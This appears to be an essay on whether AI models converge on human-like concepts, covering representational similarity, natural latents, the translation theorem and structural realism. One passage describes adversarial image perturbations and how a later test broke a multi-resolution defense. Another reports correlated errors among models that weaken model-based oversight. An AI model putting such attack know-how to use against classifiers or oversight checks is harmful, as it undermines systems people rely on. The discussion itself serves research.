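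Ramidi and Scharp propose a causal chain in place of the Platonic explanation. Things occur together in the world, so people experience them together, and then write about and photograph them together. Someone who describes a hike will probably use "mountain", "trail" and "camping", so a language model places these words close together. The chain starts with the world, but everything the models receive has passed through human experience.

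The filter affects even data that seem objective. Ordinary photographs record only the light people can see, with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, and are usually taken from eye level. Compression discards details people would not notice, and sound recordings keep the frequencies people hear. All these data also come from one planet, with its particular gravity, light and air. Training models on different datasets therefore removes less of the common influence than it appears to. For example, Lenc and Vedaldi showed that layers of a network trained on pictures of objects can work with layers of one trained on pictures of places, but people took both sets of pictures.

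A study of smell is better evidence that something besides the human filter contributes to convergence. Kumar and colleagues found that molecules with similar chemistry receive similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program given only the chemistry could predict the descriptions with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The chemical data don't depend on human noses, so human categories evidently follow real differences between molecules, although an animal with other receptors might group the same molecules differently.

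The influence of shared text is easiest to see where the text is unreliable. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four families of language models on the features of 300 writing systems. The answers from all four departed from the expected rates in nearly the same directions and by nearly the same amounts. The study attributes this to the web text that all four developers use. The models also all learn by predicting text, but that method alone cannot explain a slant towards particular claims about particular scripts.

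### Shared designs and shared training

Similarity could also come from how the networks are built. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, using CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are. The models' average CKA fell from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after it. The paper concludes that training makes models less alike, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. It also found that the models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

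The comparison with untrained models is weaker evidence than it looks. Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can be high for random vectors that have many dimensions relative to the number of inputs, so part of the 0.864 may come from the measure itself. Training can also replace one kind of similarity with another. Two networks may look alike before training because both do little more than pass on which words the input contains, and look alike afterward because both have learned to group animals.

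Another result depends on the measure in the same way. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three models that read text from left to right than between any of them and a model that reads in both directions. Design predicted CKA better than developer or data source did. However, neighbour overlap did not separate the two designs, and the study does not identify the cause. Shi and colleagues prove for two simplified kinds of learner that certain sorts of similarity reappear reliably from run to run, and that which ones do is determined by the training method in one case and the training goal in the other.

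It may be possible to separate these influences within a single representation. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose the formula

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the input X has, such as "animal" or "striped". M lists the weight the model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A turns the result into a vector, and η is error from limited training. Only Z is the same for every model. If the error is small and the attributes have nearly perpendicular directions, two inputs have close vectors when they share many attributes. Strong models would then agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but differences in M could still give the models different overall geometries. This fits the contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA in Gröger and colleagues'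 experiments.

Bangachev and colleagues found that subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the rest consistently made models more alike, so some of the difference between models comes from their design and training and can be removed. They also found that models agree more about common words than rare ones. The error seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have about ten times the error. This supports the idea that models share a signal that scarce data obscure. It does not show where the signal comes from, because the formula takes the list of attributes as given. Those attributes could reflect divisions that exist in the world itself or the ones that people write about.

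Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers' design choices may contribute to convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform as people do, and they favour methods that run well on existing chips. Both habits could make models more like each other and more like people, even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Convergence and contingency

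Biologists face a similar problem with sharks and dolphins, which have much the same shape although their ancestors looked very different. Both need to swim fast without wasting energy, and a streamlined body reduces drag. Biologists call this convergent evolution. But the shared shape also depends on both animals having a spine, which need not have evolved. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look very different from sharks. Features that depend on such accidents of history are contingent.

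*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay from May 2026, applies this pair of ideas to concepts. A convergent abstraction is a summary that different learners share because they had similar data and faced similar pressures, whether or not it is also a natural abstraction. The essay objects to the usual argument on the grounds that similar learners would agree in either case. Their agreement is therefore evidence for convergent abstractions, but it does not establish that the abstractions are natural.

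The essay argues that learners are more likely to share some concepts than others. Every physical learner has limited resources and benefits from compressing what it knows. An apple described atom by atom has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that almost any learner in our universe will develop arithmetic, geometry and the idea of an object. Learners at our scale should also develop concepts of solids, liquids, containers and tools. Concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises should appear mainly in learners that study Earth or train on human data. On this view, the concept of a promise, such as Ann's to Ben, is among those that a system trained in some other way is least likely to share.

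One commenter on the essay doubts that the two hypotheses are far apart. Nearly all learners face pressure to predict well and save resources, the commenter argues, so if those pressures are enough to make learners converge, the resulting abstractions are natural in a strong sense. The disagreement is then about how much else learners must have in common. The commenter agrees that a hypothesis requiring further shared pressures would lose the strength that made it interesting, and guesses that the human concept of "good" is not natural in the strong sense.

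### When agreement breaks under pressure

The essay's main example of contingency is image classifiers, which agree with people about most ordinary photographs but can disagree after small changes to a picture. An attacker calculates how to adjust each colour value to raise the program's score for a wrong label. The standard test limits each adjustment to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture of an apple altered this way still looks like an apple to a person, but the program may label it a toaster with great confidence.

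In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) take this as a sign that people and classifiers apply slightly different rules that usually give the same result. They also note that a picture altered to fool one model often fools others, including ones of a different design, but rarely fools people. This is a problem for premise 2, because if the structure of the world alone explained what the models have in common, people should share it too. The models might be relying on real regularities in photographs that people ignore, but in that case the structure of the world allows more than one way of recognising an apple.

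Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to bring the two rules closer together by giving a classifier several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and shifts. They took the idea from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and see objects at many levels of blur. They also combined the classifications from several layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's output from "dog" to "car" often leaves earlier layers still representing a dog. They reported that the classifier withstood about 72% of attacks on a test with ten kinds of object and 48% on a test with a hundred. The changes needed to fool it often made sense to a person. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of a cloud turned into a mountain by adding a dark outline, with the white of the cloud serving as snow. It infers that learners trained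 on internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their design forces consistency across scales.

A later test undermines the second half of this inference. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the rule for combining layers had kept attackers from seeing which way to change the picture. They prepared their attacks on a version that averaged the layers instead, and averaged over many runs to allow for the random noise. The resulting pictures lowered the original classifier's accuracy from 62% to 11% with ten kinds of object, and from 48% to 14% with a hundred. Some of the successful changes looked meaningful, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier can respond to changes that make sense to people and still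 be easy to fool.

The example shows that agreement on ordinary cases can hide a difference in concepts, which a search for extreme cases reveals. It does not show that looking at several scales is enough to produce the human concept. For values, the danger is a system that agrees with people about familiar choices but searches for the outcome that scores highest on its own version of the concept.

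### Agreement on wrong answers

If models agreed only because they were all approaching the truth, they would have no reason to agree when they are wrong. Researchers can check this with multiple-choice tests. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a fair measure has to subtract that agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

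κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed rate of agreement and c_exp is the rate for two independent models of the same accuracy. For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 1.3% of the time, so c_exp is about 0.653. If they in fact agree on 75% of the questions, κ is about 0.28. The full measure also takes account of the probability that each model gives to each option.

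Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make mistakes more varied.

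Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They found 42% agreement across 349 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. Across 71 models on another leaderboard, agreement was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On the first leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer about 7. Higher accuracy also independently increased agreement. On the second leaderboard, their analysis predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate.

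Models tend to make more similar mistakes as they improve. One possible explanation is that training first removes the mistakes peculiar to each model, leaving those that the models' common data teach or fail to correct.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data barely changed the models' result. Some correlation is expected among any sensible forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from different questions, so the size of the gap between models and humans is uncertain.

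Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors. Take again two models that are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is correct about 98% of the time (0.64/0.653). Now suppose they are both wrong on 15% of questions instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They are then both right on 75% of questions and share a wrong answer on 9%, so an answer they agree on is correct only 89% of the time (0.75/0.84), which is still more often than either model is right alone.

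Models can share mistakes for reasons other than shared human data. Test writers choose wrong answers that look plausible, and competent models may pick the most plausible one. If the official answer is wrong, models can agree on the correct answer and be marked wrong. Models can also be misled by limited evidence about the world. A learner that knew animals only by their outlines would probably group dolphins with fish, whatever its design. Correlated errors therefore do not refute premise 2 outright, but they do show that we cannot infer that something is true just because capable models agree on it. This inference is most tempting for questions about values, which have no answer key.

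### What would separate the explanations

Most existing experiments compare models that differ in design but all learned from human records. These experiments can test the influence of design, but they can't show whether models converge because of the world or because of the human records, since both explanations predict the same result. Other comparisons would separate all three influences.

| Two models compared | If the world explains the likeness | If human records explain it | If design and training explain it |
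|---|---|---|---|
| Different designs, both trained on human records | alike | alike | less alike |
| Different designs, one trained on human records and one on measurements that no person selected | alike | less alike | less alike |
| Same design, trained on two worlds with different structure | less alike | less alike | alike |

The middle comparison is the important one for premise 2. Ramidi and Scharp suggest steps towards it, such as comparing models trained on texts from very different cultures, or comparing models with the brain activity and behaviour of other primates. They also propose simulated worlds, where researchers know the underlying structure and can generate pictures, sounds and descriptions from it. Researchers could then check whether separately trained models recover that structure, and what happens when one source becomes noisy or incomplete. Li and colleagues' world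 models learned in simulated environments, but their predictors all had the same design.

A simulated world would also allow a direct test of shared error. Suppose its inhabitants always describe a certain harmless mushroom as poisonous, but their diaries also mention people who ate it and stayed well. Researchers could train several language models of different designs on these texts, and another model on direct measurements of the mushrooms and the people. If the language models agree that the mushroom is poisonous, and still do as they grow more capable, their agreement comes from the error in the texts. If the more capable ones represent it as harmless, as the model trained on measurements does, they are learning the structure of the world despite the inhabitants' mistaken account of it.

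## When two learners must share a concept

Comparisons of existing models can't yet show whether they agree because of the world or because they all learned from human records. John Wentworth and David Lorell have taken another approach, trying to prove that any two learners who predict the same observations must share certain concepts, whatever their design. A successful proof would support premise 2 without measurements of models, and would also apply to systems not yet built.

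### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth sets out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, combines three claims. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, only a small part of the information about them matters far away. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but little more than its angle of rotation affects the rest of the machine. The second is that many kinds of learner will learn to use these summaries of the relevant information. The third is that the summaries are the everyday concepts people use, such as "tree".

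Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The world might support compact summaries that only some learners find, or many learners might find summaries that people don't use. A theorem can help show that learners converge, but the other two claims are about the actual world and need evidence.

One difficulty for the claim about human concepts is that people do not all have the same ones. *Convergence of abstractions* observes that people share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about where blue ends and green begins, or what "freedom" means in a given case. A commenter on Wentworth's text gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and some took the third island for an emergency refuge, although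 sometimes no such island exists.

Another commenter therefore distinguishes between "unique" and "useful" versions of the abstraction hypothesis. In the unique version, there is one right set of concepts for any subject. In the useful version, there are several good sets, but few enough that a capable system's concepts would probably include ours.

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth himself answers that learners may use different natural abstractions, but that these are roughly discrete, so no two are almost the same. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But if two people have one, it is the same concept, even if they would define the word differently. Wentworth thinks this explains how people can learn a new word from a few examples. If there were endless slightly different concepts of snow, a few examples would not be enough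 to tell which one a speaker meant.

### Mediation and redundancy

To make the idea of a natural abstraction exact, Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with two things a learner can observe, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable, Λ, which the learner does not observe directly but uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

The mediation condition is that Λ accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once a learner knows Λ, seeing one of them no longer helps to predict the other:

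P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

The redundancy condition is that either observation is enough to work out Λ. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates the conditions with a field of tulips and sunflowers. The tulips are red and less than 1 metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and usually more than 1.5 metres tall. Colour helps to predict height across the whole field but not within either species, so species mediates between colour and height. Either colour or height is enough to identify the species, so species is redundant. Together, the conditions require a variable to contain all the information that the two observations share, and nothing else.

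Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that shared value is known. Height and weight don't meet this condition. Taller adults tend to be heavier, but people don't fall into separate groups by height and weight as the flowers do, and no informative variable can be calculated exactly from height alone and also from weight alone.

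### A worked example with coins

In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Two quantities from information theory measure how far they are from holding exactly. H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains after learning B, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. I(A; B | C) is how much learning B reduces uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Mediation holds exactly when I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, and redundancy holds exactly when H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both 0. Small values mean a condition nearly holds.

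For example, suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and flips it several times, then the same number of times again. X₁ is the first batch of flips, X₂ is the second, and Λ is the kind of coin.

Mediation holds exactly because the flips are independent once we know which side the coin favours. With one flip per batch, heads on the first flip raises the probability of heads on the second from 50% to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). But if we know that the coin favours heads, the probability is 90% whatever the first flip showed.

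Redundancy holds only approximately, because even a coin that favours heads can produce a run of tails. The error shrinks quickly as the batches grow:

| Flips in each batch | Uncertainty about the coin after seeing one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.14 bits |
| 5 | 0.043 bits |
| 10 | 0.0027 bits |

The kind of coin is therefore a poor natural latent between single flips and a very good one between batches of ten. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias. Treating each roll as a separate observation gives weak guarantees, but splitting the rolls into two batches of 500 gives much better ones.

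They also work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias (its probability of heads) could be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. The bias again mediates exactly, but 1,000 flips determine it only to within about 0.03, so its exact value is not redundant.

A coarser variable is whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. One batch nearly always reveals this about the other, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, because the majority is in real doubt only when the bias is close to one half. But this variable is a poor mediator. Someone who knows only that most flips were heads still learns a lot about the second batch from seeing 900 heads in the first, since the second will probably have about 900 too. Rounding the bias gives an intermediate variable, and finer rounding improves mediation but reduces redundancy.

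### The translation theorem

Suppose two learners, Ann and Ben (who could be a machine), make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Ann's variable is redundant and Ben's mediates, then Ben's determines Ann's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Ben's variable could calculate the value of Ann's.

The proof is easiest to follow in the exact case. Ann's variable can be calculated from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Suppose Ben's variable didn't determine Ann's. Then someone who knew Ben's variable could calculate Ann's from X₁ and learn something new about X₂, because calculating Ann's variable from X₂ must give the same value. But Ben's variable mediates between X₁ and X₂, so once it is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. Ben's variable must therefore determine Ann's.

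*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof that also covers the approximate case. If R is Ann's variable and M is Ben's, then

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂)

The uncertainty about Ann's variable given Ben's is at most the sum of the errors in the conditions. In the example of the bag with two kinds of coin and ten flips per batch, suppose R is the kind of coin. If Ben's variable mediates exactly, then knowing it leaves at most 0.0054 bits (0 + 0.0027 + 0.0027) of uncertainty about R, whatever other information it contains.

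For the coin with an unknown bias, let M be the bias and R be whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The first batch of flips determines R exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, so knowing the bias must leave at most 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits.

If Ann and Ben each have a natural latent, each latent determines the other. Ann and Ben may use different names or numbers for the values, but their latents carry the same information, and in this exact sense the two learners share a concept.

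Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Ann's variable mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it can be calculated from any mediating variable Ben might use. Without further assumptions about Ben, her variable must be a natural latent. Ben might memorise the first batch and use X₁ itself as his variable. X₁ mediates, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from seeing it again, so Ann's variable must be calculable from X₁. Ben might have memorised X₂ instead, so her variable must be calculable from X₂ as well, which makes it a natural latent.

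### What the theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that Ann and Ben assign the same probabilities to the observations. If a system predicts a subject much better than people do, the assumption fails for that subject. Even approximate agreement may not be enough. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader suggests that if it were, even a superintelligence would need counterparts to human concepts wherever its predictions were not much better than ours. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the theorems don't always hold up under small disagreements about the observations, although they have a version based on the lengths of computer programs that does. The assumption may therefore fail for the systems that matter most to the argument about AI safety.

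The learners must also divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and Ben's variable must explain nearly all the connection between the two parts. If Ben has noticed only part of a pattern, his variable may not determine Ann's.

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees less than most people mean by having a concept. If Ben memorises the flips, someone could work out the kind of coin from his record, but Ben may never have thought about kinds of coin. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is simple or easy to find. The Polynesian navigators may be an example. They and modern sailors could both predict when a boat would reach land, so both methods had to track roughly where the boat was. Yet outsiders had to work hard to translate one method into the other.

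Wentworth and Lorell offer a further argument that real learners will use natural latents directly. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that matters for the next 1,000. The bias is also the largest piece of information that can be calculated from either set of rolls alone. A system with limited capacity has reason to keep the smallest adequate summary, and a system that must cope with faulty inputs has reason to rely on information available from several places. This argument is plausible but informal, and the theorem does not prove that learners will behave this way. Wentworth and Lorell also warn that anyone trying to apply the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused."

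### Noisy summaries and the proof of 2026

Some variables nearly qualify as natural latents even though no observation reveals their value. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone gets goose pimples. Suppose both happen at about the same temperature. Once we know the temperature, looking at the mirror doesn't help us predict the goose pimples. Once we have seen the mirror, checking for goose pimples adds almost nothing to what we know about the temperature, but we still don't know exactly how warm the room is.

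The temperature here is a stochastic natural latent. It meets a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that a learner who has seen one observation gets no more information about Λ from the other. A deterministic natural latent meets the stricter condition that it can be calculated from either observation. In this example, it would be whether the room is in the temperature range in which the mirror fogs.

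The translation theorem is cleaner for deterministic latents, but stochastic ones are easier to find in data. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that any system with an approximate stochastic latent also has a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They offered a reward for a proof in *$500 Bounty Problem* in April 2025 and published their own proof that August, but it contained an error they could not repair. The translation theorem holds without this result, but it might then apply to fewer systems, because some with stochastic latents might have no deterministic one.

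In August 2026, Lorell proved the result with the help of language models, in a form the proof checker Lean could verify. For any two observations with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times that of the best stochastic one, where C is a fixed number. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Other contributors lowered this to 96 and extended the result to more than two observations. They also showed that C cannot be below 1.948, and Lorell's numerical tests suggest the true value is about 2.

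The size of C matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.1 bits, C = 96 guarantees only that some deterministic latent has an error below 9.6 bits, a bound that is useless for a variable with two values. With C = 2, the bound would be 0.2 bits.

A single natural latent also cannot represent a system of concepts in which an oak is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows many latent variables, each attached to the observations it helps explain. It favours models that store each piece of information only where it is needed. If two learners both do this perfectly, each concept, together with the more general ones above it, carries the same information for both. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result. *Research directions in condensation* gives an example where the information is organised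 almost perfectly, in which the concepts are the biases of several dice and the observations are repeated rolls.

### Does the gas choose its own description?

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of all the molecules in two small regions some distance apart. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature, so the temperature is nearly redundant. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, so the random error in such an estimate is less than one part in 100 million. Given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other, because many collisions have scrambled any other connection. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent.

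Some critics argue that even here the concepts do not come from the physics alone. The molecules' positions and speeds vary continuously, so a gas has infinitely many possible detailed states. To define its entropy by counting the states that look the same from the outside, physicists have to divide the possibilities into cells, which is called coarse-graining. The laws governing the molecules don't determine the size or shape of these cells. Entropy calculated from the exact probability distribution over detailed states never increases in an isolated gas. It grows only under a coarser description, which somebody has to choose. An observer with other instruments or interests might choose a different description and end up with different large-scale variables.

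This is a good objection to the idea that microscopic physics alone determines the large-scale concepts. It is weaker against the claim that temperature is a natural latent, because changing the size of the cells doesn't change the temperature. It only adds a constant to the entropy of a given amount of gas, and temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy.

The two conditions also rule out most alternative descriptions. Classifying the states of each region by whether it contains an even or odd number of molecules is a definite coarse-graining, but it is not redundant, because knowing the answer for one region doesn't help predict the answer for the other. Temperature meets both conditions, whether or not anyone is interested in it.

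The reply is limited because the conditions can select a variable only after someone has chosen what to compare. If X₁ and X₂ are neighbouring layers a few nanometres thick, molecules pass between them almost immediately, and the layers share far more than a temperature. The time between the states being compared also matters. A heated room's temperature is almost constant over a second, so it connects the room's state now with its state a second later. Over a week, the temperature changes many times, and more lasting facts, such as how well the walls keep in heat, connect the two states instead. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* accepts this dependence, describing a latent as natural only relative to a set of data.

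People and AI systems that work with the same rooms and engines have good reason to compare the same large regions of gas over minutes and hours, but a learner that tracked single molecules over nanoseconds might not. The gas example therefore supports the idea that learners share concepts when they deal with the world at similar scales. This brings the natural abstraction hypothesis closer to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, according to which learners share concepts because they face similar data and pressures.

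Critics also point out that temperature has no single physical basis. In a gas of molecules, it reflects the molecules' average energy of motion. A gas of photons also has a temperature, even though photons have no mass. Temperature can still be a natural latent in each system, because the conditions concern only what can be learned about one region from others. But the theorem gives no reason for a learner to treat the two temperatures as the same concept.

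### Trees and consent

The theorem applies most easily to a concept such as "oak". Let X₁ be a tree's leaves and X₂ its bark. An expert can usually recognise an oak from either, and the species explains much of the connection between them. A system that predicted leaves and bark as people do, and whose latent variables explained the connection, would therefore have the information needed to tell oaks from birches, even if it had never read about trees. A complete model would need further variables, because age and disease can also affect both leaves and bark.

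"Tree" itself is a little harder. Oaks, pines and palms all have tall stems and live for many years, but they are not each other's closest relatives, and no sharp boundary separates trees from shrubs. The theorem would support a shared grasp of the features that typically go together in trees, but it doesn't guarantee which plants a system would count as trees.

The concept can survive new discoveries, though. Wentworth notes that when people looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they learned more about the same things they had always called trees. They did not conclude that trees had never existed and that the forests were full of "cell-trees" instead.

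One commenter on Wentworth's text expects such concepts to be easier to recover than "justice". On this view, a concept is likely to be recoverable if it depends mostly on the thing it describes rather than on the history of the people who use it. Human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently.

Consent raises the same problem. Suppose hospital patients sign a form before an operation, and 5% of them sign only because someone has threatened or deceived them. If the form looks the same either way, reading it leaves our uncertainty about whether a given patient consented unchanged at 0.29 bits. The bound in the theorem is then at least 0.29 bits, which is no better than knowing nothing. A system could predict the forms perfectly without having any variable for consent. A reader of *Natural Latents* observes that people often care about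 things that the usual sensor data does not determine.

Richer observations would help. What Ann says beforehand, how she behaves on the day and what she tells Ben a year later all depend partly on whether she understood the operation and whether anyone threatened her. If her earlier and later behaviour each reveal these facts, the facts may be close to natural latents between the two, and the theorem would then apply to them. But consent also depends on how much understanding is enough and how much pressure is too much, and people set these limits differently at different times and places.

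Once people have set the limits of a concept, those limits can become a fact about the world that other learners need to know. Wentworth agrees with the commenter that a concept that did not start out natural can become natural if influential agents use it. Courts and hospitals act on their definitions of consent, so learning the courts' definition can help a model predict verdicts from police files. The model learns the rule of one legal system, and it may have to learn a different rule in another country.

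People also revise such concepts for reasons that have little to do with prediction. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to any height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this would have let landowners forbid flights overhead, so the law changed. A system could have learned the old concept of ownership perfectly from past cases, but predicting the new one would also have required information about what people wanted from the law.

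## Theory change and structural realism: what successful theories share

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about shared concepts applies to learners that make the same predictions, so it may not cover a future AI system that predicts much better than people do. The history of science has many similar cases, since a new theory usually predicts better than the one it replaces. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what old and new theories have in common, and many of their arguments carry over to neural networks. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is getting closer to the truth.

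### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe, such as electrons. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this in 1975, writing that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle." Satellite navigation, for example, depends on clock corrections that physicists calculate from relativity. Without them, positions would drift by roughly 10 kilometres a day. If relativity were badly wrong about space and time, the corrections would work only by an extraordinary coincidence.

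Convergent realism adds claims about how one theory replaces another. According to Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), convergent realists hold that theories in mature sciences are typically close to the truth, that later theories are closer, and that their central terms refer to real things. They also hold that a new theory preserves the relations in the old one, usually by including the old theory as a special case, and explains why the old one worked as well as it did. They say that these claims explain the success of science, and that this success is evidence for the claims.

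Premise 2 of the argument about AI has much the same form. According to this premise, capable models agree because they have all learned the structure of the world.

One objection is that success is weak evidence of truth if true theories are rare. Suppose every true theory predicts well, and so do 1% of false ones. If one candidate theory in five is true, a successful theory has a 96% chance of being true (0.2/0.208). If only one in a thousand is true, the chance is 9%. Nobody knows the real proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender conclude from this that philosophers should argue about particular theories rather than try to defend science as a whole.

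### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

Laudan replies to the realists with evidence from history. In the early nineteenth century, physicists explained light as a wave in the ether, an invisible substance filling all of space. Ether theories accounted for reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version also made the surprising prediction that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which experimenters then found. James Clerk Maxwell, the founder of modern electromagnetic theory, considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists now believe that it does not exist.

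Laudan lists about a dozen such cases, including phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, and caloric, a fluid that was supposed to be heat. He guesses that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something, there were six whose terms do not. A theory can also fail even though its central terms refer to something real. Atoms are real, but the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists worked so badly that most of them gave it up.

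Many philosophers read this as a pessimistic induction, in which past theories succeeded and proved false, so present ones probably will too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that this version is weak. It is unclear how to count theories or where the ratio of six to one comes from, and the evidence for modern physiology is far better than it ever was for the four humours. Laudan's cases are more damaging as an attack on the link between success and truth. If a theory can succeed while being wrong about what exists, its success doesn't show that it is right about what exists.

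Realists responded by defending only parts of old theories. Philip Kitcher distinguishes the working parts of a theory, which its explanations and predictions depend on, from parts that merely seem to be required. Stathis Psillos argues that the parts responsible for success generally survived into later theories. Kyle Stanford (2003) calls such defences Pyrrhic victories. He objects that realists use current theory to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, so the two answers are bound to match. Psillos replies that historians can find out what a past prediction depended on without asking what happened to the theory later.

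### Fresnel's equation with and without the ether

The ether is also the main example for a compromise called structural realism, which holds that successful theories are right about how things are related but may be wrong about what those things are. Henri Poincaré proposed the idea in 1900, when French intellectuals were citing discarded theories as proof that science had failed. John Worrall revived it in 1989.

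Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, his equation is

R/I = −sin(i − r)/sin(i + r)

I and R are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves. The incoming ray and the ray inside the glass make angles i and r with a line perpendicular to the surface. The minus sign means reflection reverses the vibration.

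When light meets the glass head-on, both angles are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so we consider very small angles instead. The sine of a small angle is nearly the angle itself, and by the law of refraction, i is about 1.5 times r for ordinary glass. The ratio is then −(1.5r − r)/(1.5r + r) = −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects 0.2² = 4% of the light. A window has two surfaces and reflects nearly 8%, which is why people can see themselves in one at night.

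The head-on case is simple enough to derive from each theory. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected one R and the one inside the glass T, and let n = 1.5. Fresnel assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together, so

1 + R = T

He also assumed that no energy is lost. In his model, the ether is denser in glass and waves travel more slowly there, with the result that a wave of a given amplitude carries n times as much energy per second as in air. This gives 1 − R² = nT². Dividing by the first equation leaves

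1 − R = nT

The solution is R = −0.2 and T = 0.8.

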